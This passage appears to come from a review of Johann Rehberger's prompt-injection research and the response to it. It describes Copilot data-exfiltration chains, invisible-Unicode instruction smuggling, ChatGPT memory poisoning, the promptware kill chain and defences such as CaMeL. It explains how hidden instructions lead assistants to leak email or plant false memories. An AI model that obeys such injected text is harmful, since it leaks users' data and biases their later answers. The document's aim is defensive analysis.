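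In June 2026 the security company Varonis published a third chain, SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824), which again needed one click. In Rehberger's attack the victim clicked a link that Copilot had written, whereas *SearchLeak* (Varonis, 2026) began with a click on a genuine Microsoft link that opened Copilot's search page. This link contained a search query, which Copilot treated as instructions. *Reprompt* (Taler, 2026) describes an earlier one-click attack by Varonis on Copilot Personal, the consumer version, where the company first found this technique.

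The query told Copilot to find an email and put its title into the address of an image. Microsoft's safeguard turned such image code into plain text only after Copilot had finished its answer, and by then the browser had already requested the image. The security policy allowed images from Bing, and Bing's image search servers requested the attacker's address, passing on the email's title. Tenable's bypass of ChatGPT's url_safe check also used Bing as the trusted domain, but it worked differently.

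Microsoft has patched SearchLeak. Varonis advises sanitizing an answer before the browser displays any of it, and checking whether trusted domains will fetch URLs supplied by strangers. It also notes that each of the three weaknesses might have seemed manageable alone. Rehberger made the same argument in January 2024. The combination is still difficult to rate. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft labelled SearchLeak critical but gave it 6.5 out of 10 on CVSS, the industry's severity scale, which is a medium score. The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

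### How models and products treat invisible characters

Filtering the Tags block does not remove all invisible text. In *Sneaky Bits*, published on Embrace The Red in 2025, Rehberger described another encoding that needs only two invisible characters, one for 0 and the other for 1. The letter h is 01101000 in binary, so it becomes eight invisible characters. This encoding uses many characters, but it can represent any data. Paul Butler had already described a more compact method using variation selectors, 256 invisible characters that normally adjust how the preceding character looks.

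Models are less likely to follow instructions hidden in these encodings without help. Rehberger writes that many models treat tag characters directly as instructions, but that with the other methods they generally need an explanation of the code or a tool that can run a decoding program.

In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) measured how much such help matters by asking five models from OpenAI and Anthropic trivia questions that contained a hidden instruction to give a different answer. The instruction was written either in tag characters or in a two-character code like Rehberger's. With no tools and no hint about the hidden text, the models followed the instruction in at most 1.1% of cases. With a tool for running code, they followed it in between 0% and 11% of cases. When the system prompt also pointed out the hidden characters, Claude Opus 4 followed every instruction in tag characters,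 while GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of those in the two-character code but almost none in tag characters.

The high figures may still be relevant to real attacks, because an attacker who controls only an email or web page cannot edit the system prompt but can put a hint in the document itself. Rehberger did this against Amazon Q, a coding assistant built on Claude. He placed a short visible phrase before the hidden text, telling the model to decode it, and found that this made the attack more reliable. Graves did not test hints of that kind, so the success rate for an ordinary attacker probably lies between the two extremes. It may also have changed since the study, which used models from 2024 and 2025.

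Graves suspects that tokenizers explain the difference between the companies, but OpenAI's filtering is another possible explanation. Rehberger wrote in Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection* in August 2025 that OpenAI was the only vendor he knew of that had dealt with tag characters in the model or its API, the interface other companies' software uses to access the model. To his knowledge, Anthropic did not intend to, which left every developer building on Claude to handle them. Amazon fixed its assistant about a month after his report, without a public advisory. Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* reports that the software company Sourcegraph also fixed its coding agent.

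Google accepted Rehberger's first report about Gemini as a valid bug in February 2024, when Google's models were poor at following instructions in hidden text. Gemini 2.5, released in 2025, followed them frequently, and the weakness remained that August. Android Authority later reported tests by the researcher Viktor Markopoulos in which Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek were susceptible, while ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude had protections. FireTail's *Peek a boo 🫣 Emoji Smuggling and Modern LLMs* (2026) found that hidden text attached to emoji worked on Gemini and, at the second attempt, on Grok, but not on ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek or Meta's assistant.

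Results for "Claude" can depend on which product the tester used. In February 2026, Rehberger added an invisible command to a copy of a skill published by OpenAI. A skill is a file of instructions that gives an agent an extra ability. With automatic approval switched on, Claude Code ran the command. He reports in Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills* that when he tried again on 10 February, Claude Code consistently detected the hidden text and refused, but the claude.ai website had no such protection for skills. He could not tell whether the change was deliberate. He also scanned two public collections of skills and found invisible characters, mostly in emoji, but no hidden instructions.

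Kochavi and Wolstencroft (2026), in *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion*, report for Microsoft that phishers now put invisible characters to a simpler use, hiding words from email filters. For example, an invisible character in the middle of "funding" stops a filter from matching the word, while the reader sees nothing odd. The News International's *Microsoft finds phishers using AI prompt-injection trick* (2026) reports that Microsoft found these emails while looking for prompt injection, and that its detections rose from about 21,000 messages on 8 February to more than 1.3 million the next day. Invisible characters in an email are therefore a good reason for suspicion, but they don't prove that anyone is attacking an AI system.

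## How the security community received and used the work

Journalists and researchers wrote a good deal about Rehberger's exploits, but very little about the London talk itself.

### The talk

Before the conference, Black Hat named Rehberger's talk as one of three highlights among 41 briefings, in an announcement that ITSPmagazine ran as promotional content under the title *Black Hat Announces Content Lineup for Black Hat Europe 2024*. Leyden previewed the talk alongside others on AI in the trade publication CSO, but mistook Embrace The Red for a security company. Schwartz (2024) picked 20 promising sessions in *Previewing Black Hat Europe 2024 in London*, several of them about AI, but did not include Rehberger's.

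Accounts by attendees are scarce. CSO's round-up, *Black Hat Europe 2024*, reported that attacks on chatbots were prominent that week but did not name Rehberger's talk. Simon Moffatt, who attended the conference, described five briefings in Security Boulevard's *Review of Blackhat EMEA 2024* (2024), and none was about AI. These omissions are weak evidence about the talk's quality, since the conference ran several sessions at once. Black Hat later repeated the talk in a webinar sponsored by the company Knostic. The sponsorship suggests commercial interest in the subject but doesn't show how the London audience responded.

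### How serious was the ChatGPT flaw?

The exploits, especially SpAIware, had already drawn attention that autumn. Bruce Schneier, a widely read security writer, summarised the news reports in Schneier on Security's *Hacking ChatGPT by Planting False Memories into Its Data* (2024) but did not say how serious he thought the flaw was. Al-Sibai called the memory feature "very easily exploited" in *You Can Insert False Memories Into ChatGPT, Researcher Finds*. The headline of TechRadar's *Hacker creates false memories in ChatGPT to steal victim data* included the caveat that "it might not be as bad as it sounds".

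TechRadar reassured its readers on the grounds that OpenAI had partly fixed the flaw and users could turn memory off. For the attack to work, the victim also had to open hostile content with ChatGPT and overlook the notice that it had saved a memory. One of Schneier's readers asked whether the flaw was any different from those that browser makers fix every week.

One difference is that a single exposure could affect every later conversation. Requiring the user to open hostile content is also weak protection, because people use these assistants to read pages and documents that strangers wrote. TechRadar itself noted that such content could still write to memory after the fix. Its headline was fairer about stolen conversations, but that reassurance did not last, because by early October Rehberger had reported new ways to extract data.

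Each false memory belonged to a single account, so an attacker had to infect each victim separately. Some readers made the flaw sound worse than it was. A commenter on Schneier's blog thought the false memories might enter a global memory shared by all users.

Vendors also disagreed about how serious these flaws were. In the week after the conference, Rehberger published several flaws in xAI's chatbot Grok; xAI had closed all his reports as "Informational". The next day he announced that Anthropic had fixed a data leak in Claude's iOS app. Both posts appear in Willison's *19 posts tagged “johann-rehberger”*, which collects his commentary on Rehberger's work.

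In December 2025 Willison wondered whether anyone would care about prompt injection without a prominent case of real economic harm. He was discussing an essay in which Rehberger used Diane Vaughan's idea of "normalization of deviance", where an organisation ignores a safety rule, nothing goes wrong, and ignoring the rule becomes normal. Rehberger thinks AI companies are making this mistake when they treat the absence of a successful attack as evidence of security. The warning is reasonable, but it does not show how serious any particular flaw is. There may be no known victims because attackers have not tried yet, because nobody noticed, or because the attack is not worth the effort.

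### MITRE and garak

MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue that security teams use to describe attacks on AI. ATLAS has a case study of the ChatGPT memory attack that credits Embrace The Red. A third-party copy, PromptRiskDB's *Hacking ChatGPT’s Memories with Prompt Injection*, divides the attack into seven steps, starting with the preparation of a shared Google Doc that has the injection hidden in its header. The last step is harm to a user misled by the false memories, and none of the steps is data exfiltration. The case study therefore covers the attack whose report OpenAI had closed as a model safety issue, not the later exfiltration attack that OpenAI fixed.

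MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* defines the broader technique of making lasting changes to an agent's behaviour through its memory or earlier messages in a thread, but does not mention Rehberger. His Black Hat biography mentions contributions to both ATLAS and ATT&CK without describing them. The case study is good evidence that his work entered the catalogue, but he may have helped to put it there.

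Garak, an open-source program that tests language models for weaknesses, includes three kinds of invisible-text probe. Garak's *Ascii Smuggling* cites Rehberger only for the probe that uses "Sneaky Bits", his two-character encoding. The developers changed how the encoding represents spaces because their version seemed to work a little better. They don't credit him for the probe that uses tag characters, which is fair because Riley Goodside made that discovery.

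MITRE added an entry for invisible Unicode to ATT&CK on 22 April 2026. *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2026) names Menachem Goldstein and Rich Rafferty as contributors, and its example is GlassWorm, malware that hid its code from people reading it in an editor. It mentions prompt injection only as another use of the technique. The entry shows that hidden text had become a mainstream security concern, but it gives no reason to attribute that to Rehberger.

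### The promptware kill chain

The most extensive use of Rehberger's work came in January 2026, in a paper Schneier co-wrote. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman et al., 2026) examined 36 attacks and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026, 12 of which Rehberger had published. It proposes a different way to classify these attacks, and argues that "prompt injection" is too narrow a name for them because they now behave like malware. It calls them "promptware" instead. The word was already in use when the paper came out. Researchers from Technion and Intuit had been due to speak about "PromptWares" at the same Black Hat Europe as Rehberger.

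A kill chain is the series of stages through which an attack proceeds. Defenders use it to look for places to interrupt the attack. Brodt and colleagues list seven:

1. **Initial access:** the attacker's text enters the context window.
2. **Privilege escalation:** the text makes the model do something that its training or instructions forbid, which is also known as jailbreaking.
3. **Reconnaissance:** the text makes the model find out what data and tools it can reach.
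4. **Persistence:** the instructions survive in memory, or in an email or document that the application may retrieve again.
5. **Command and control:** the compromised application fetches new instructions.
6. **Lateral movement:** the attack spreads to other agents, applications or users.
7. **Actions on objective:** the attacker gets the intended result, such as stolen data or a program running on the victim's machine.

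An attack can skip stages, and none of the 36 went through more than five. The paper is inconsistent about how many went through at least four. The count is at least 21 in the abstract, at least fifteen in the introduction, and 22 in the table of cases. Of those 22, seven date from 2024 and fifteen from 2025 or January 2026, so the introduction's figure matches the count for the later period alone.

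Four stages is also a lower bar than it sounds. In the table, 33 of the 36 cases get credit for initial access, privilege escalation and an objective, so any one of the other stages brings them to four. Eight of Rehberger's twelve attacks reach that number. The scores for four of his attacks from 2024 show how the scheme works:

| Attack | Persistence | Command and control | Total stages |
|---|---|---|---|
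| Email theft through Microsoft 365 Copilot | Yes, because the hostile email stays in the mailbox | No | 4 |
| SpAIware in ChatGPT | Yes, in memory | No | 4 |
| Remote control of ChatGPT ("ZombAI") | Yes, in memory | Yes | 5 |
| Takeover of a computer through Claude Computer Use | No | No, because ordinary malware made the connection | 3 |

Rehberger put all four under loss of confidentiality. The kill chain separates them and shows where a fix takes effect. OpenAI's fix for SpAIware, for instance, blocked the theft at the last stage but left persistence intact, so people could disagree about whether the company had solved the problem.

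However, the number of stages is a poor measure of severity. The Claude attack has the lowest score of the four, although it gave Rehberger control of a whole computer. Describing what the victim loses, as the talk does, is a better way to judge severity.

Some of the scoring is also generous. Brodt and colleagues count Copilot's automatic search as privilege escalation, but Copilot normally searched without asking. They count the stored email as persistence, though Rehberger did not show it taking effect again in a later conversation. A stricter scorer could give the Copilot attack two stages instead of four.

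The authors conclude that attacks have grown more elaborate. None of their three cases from 2023 reached four stages, compared with seven of the 12 from 2024 and 15 of the 21 since. That fits the spread of products with memory and tools. But they chose prominent cases, most of them demonstrations by researchers, who have little reason to publish a simpler attack than the last one. The trend is therefore much stronger evidence of what had become possible than of what criminals were doing.

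Brodt and colleagues found that most defensive work addresses the first two stages. They list no defences against reconnaissance and only three kinds each for command and control and lateral movement. To counter poisoned memories, they suggest asking the user to confirm each memory, as Rehberger had recommended to OpenAI. They rate this as moderately inconvenient and note that users can still approve a memory they should have rejected.

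### Memory poisoning as advertising

The best evidence of memory manipulation outside research comes from marketing. In February 2026 Microsoft reported that companies were hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking the button opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, containing a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

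Microsoft's researchers checked links in email traffic for 60 days and found about 50 such prompts from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. Some were meant to plant whole passages of advertising copy. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free tools, advertised by their makers as a way to "build presence in AI memory", made the buttons easy to add.

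This supports Rehberger's view that false memories matter even when no data leaks. Someone who asks for financial advice may get a biased answer weeks after clicking a button, without knowing why. But Microsoft counted attempts and did not measure how many succeeded. It said results varied between assistants and over time, and that some previously reported behaviour no longer worked in Copilot. Its sample came only from links in email, so it can't show how common the buttons are on the web.

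The companies' text arrived as the user's own request, so it did not have to get past the safeguards an assistant applies to web pages. This is a problem for the strongest proposed defences, which generally treat the user's requests as trusted.

### Whether better design can fix prompt injection

In *37C3 New Important Instructions*, his slides for a December 2023 talk, Rehberger wrote that prompt injection had no deterministic solution and that "there might never be one". In his 2024 paper, he was slightly more cautious and wrote that no such fix currently existed.

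The claim has held up well for defences that rely on the model or a filter to recognise hostile text. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence. In one study, attackers who knew how each defence worked beat most of twelve published defences more than 90% of the time. In tests of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025, the attack success rate rose from 4.7% with one attempt to 63% with a hundred. In November 2026, a team with ties to Google DeepMind concluded in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that prompt injection was "quite far from solved", even though models had nearly perfect scores on some benchmarks. More capable models also write better attacks.

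Since 2025, researchers have put more effort into limiting what a deceived model can do. The best-known design is CaMeL, by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains how CaMeL divides the work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request but no untrusted data. It writes the steps of the task as a Python program, as *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes. A quarantined model processes the emails or web pages but cannot call tools. A separate interpreter runs the program, tracks the source of each piece of data, and checks a set of rules before every tool call.

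If Copilot had worked this way when Rehberger attacked it, a request to summarise one email would have produced a program that fetched that email, summarised it and displayed the result. The email's hidden instructions could not have added a search for other messages, because the program was complete before any model read the email. The same separation should stop a web page from saving a memory when the user asked only for a summary. But it would not stop the quarantined model from writing a false summary, so a scam message like the one Rehberger produced in Google Docs could still reach the user.

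Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants prompt injections in an agent's work, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens. No attacks succeeded of the kind CaMeL was designed to stop.

Protecting an agent with long-term memory seems harder. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads an invoice on Monday and pays it on Tuesday. The invoice contains the attacker's bank account number, which is dangerous even though it is not an instruction. The paper's design lets the planning model see a description of each stored item but not its contents, and it labels the contents so that untrusted data cannot control a sensitive action. One standard attack succeeded 0% of the time on ordinary AgentDojo tasks and 0.2% of the time on tasks that spanned several requests.

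With those controls on, the agent completed 29% of the ordinary tasks, down from 53%, and 35.3% of the longer ones, down from 62.5%. The rates fell mainly because many legitimate tasks depend on outside data. For example, paying an invoice requires an account number that someone else supplied, and the system cannot determine from the number's origin whether it is genuine.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a less restrictive design in which a model can still use tools after reading untrusted data, but the system limits which calls it can make. This is close to Rehberger's advice to disable automatic tool calls after untrusted text enters a chat, but it allows finer control over which calls remain available.

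These guarantees don't cover every leak. A program can reveal a secret through the choices it makes, without copying the secret into an outgoing message, as in Schwartzman's attack on ChatGPT. CaMeL's own developers demonstrated similar leaks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) offers a formal guarantee that covers such choices. The guarantee is probabilistic because a model's output varies, and it doesn't cover what an attacker might learn from whether the program finishes.

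The designs also depend on text being correctly labeled as trusted or untrusted. If a user pastes in a stranger's text or clicks one of the buttons that Microsoft found, the system may treat the attacker's words as a trusted request and act on them.

These designs also have not faced the kind of testing that broke the earlier defences. Narisetty and colleagues tried an adaptive attack, one written with the defence in mind, on Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of permissions. Progent had cut the average success rate of ordinary attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. This is encouraging, but they used one small model and one handwritten attack, and they say the result does not settle the question.

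Rehberger's claim that prompt injection has no deterministic solution therefore still holds for the model itself. It is too pessimistic if it means that developers can offer no firm guarantees. They can rule out particular consequences, provided that the labels and rules are right and users accept an assistant that refuses some legitimate work. This is compatible with the advice Rehberger drew from his claim, which was that developers should document the security guarantees their applications *can* make.

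Rehberger recommends limiting the damage coding agents can do by running them in a sandbox (an isolated environment) with restricted network access and no access to the user's credentials. In August 2026 Willison agreed that this was the only safe way to run an agent that might attract an attacker, and called him "one of the most credible prompt injection researchers active today". A sandbox suits a coding agent that needs only one project's files, but it helps much less with an assistant like Copilot, which needs the user's private email to do its job.
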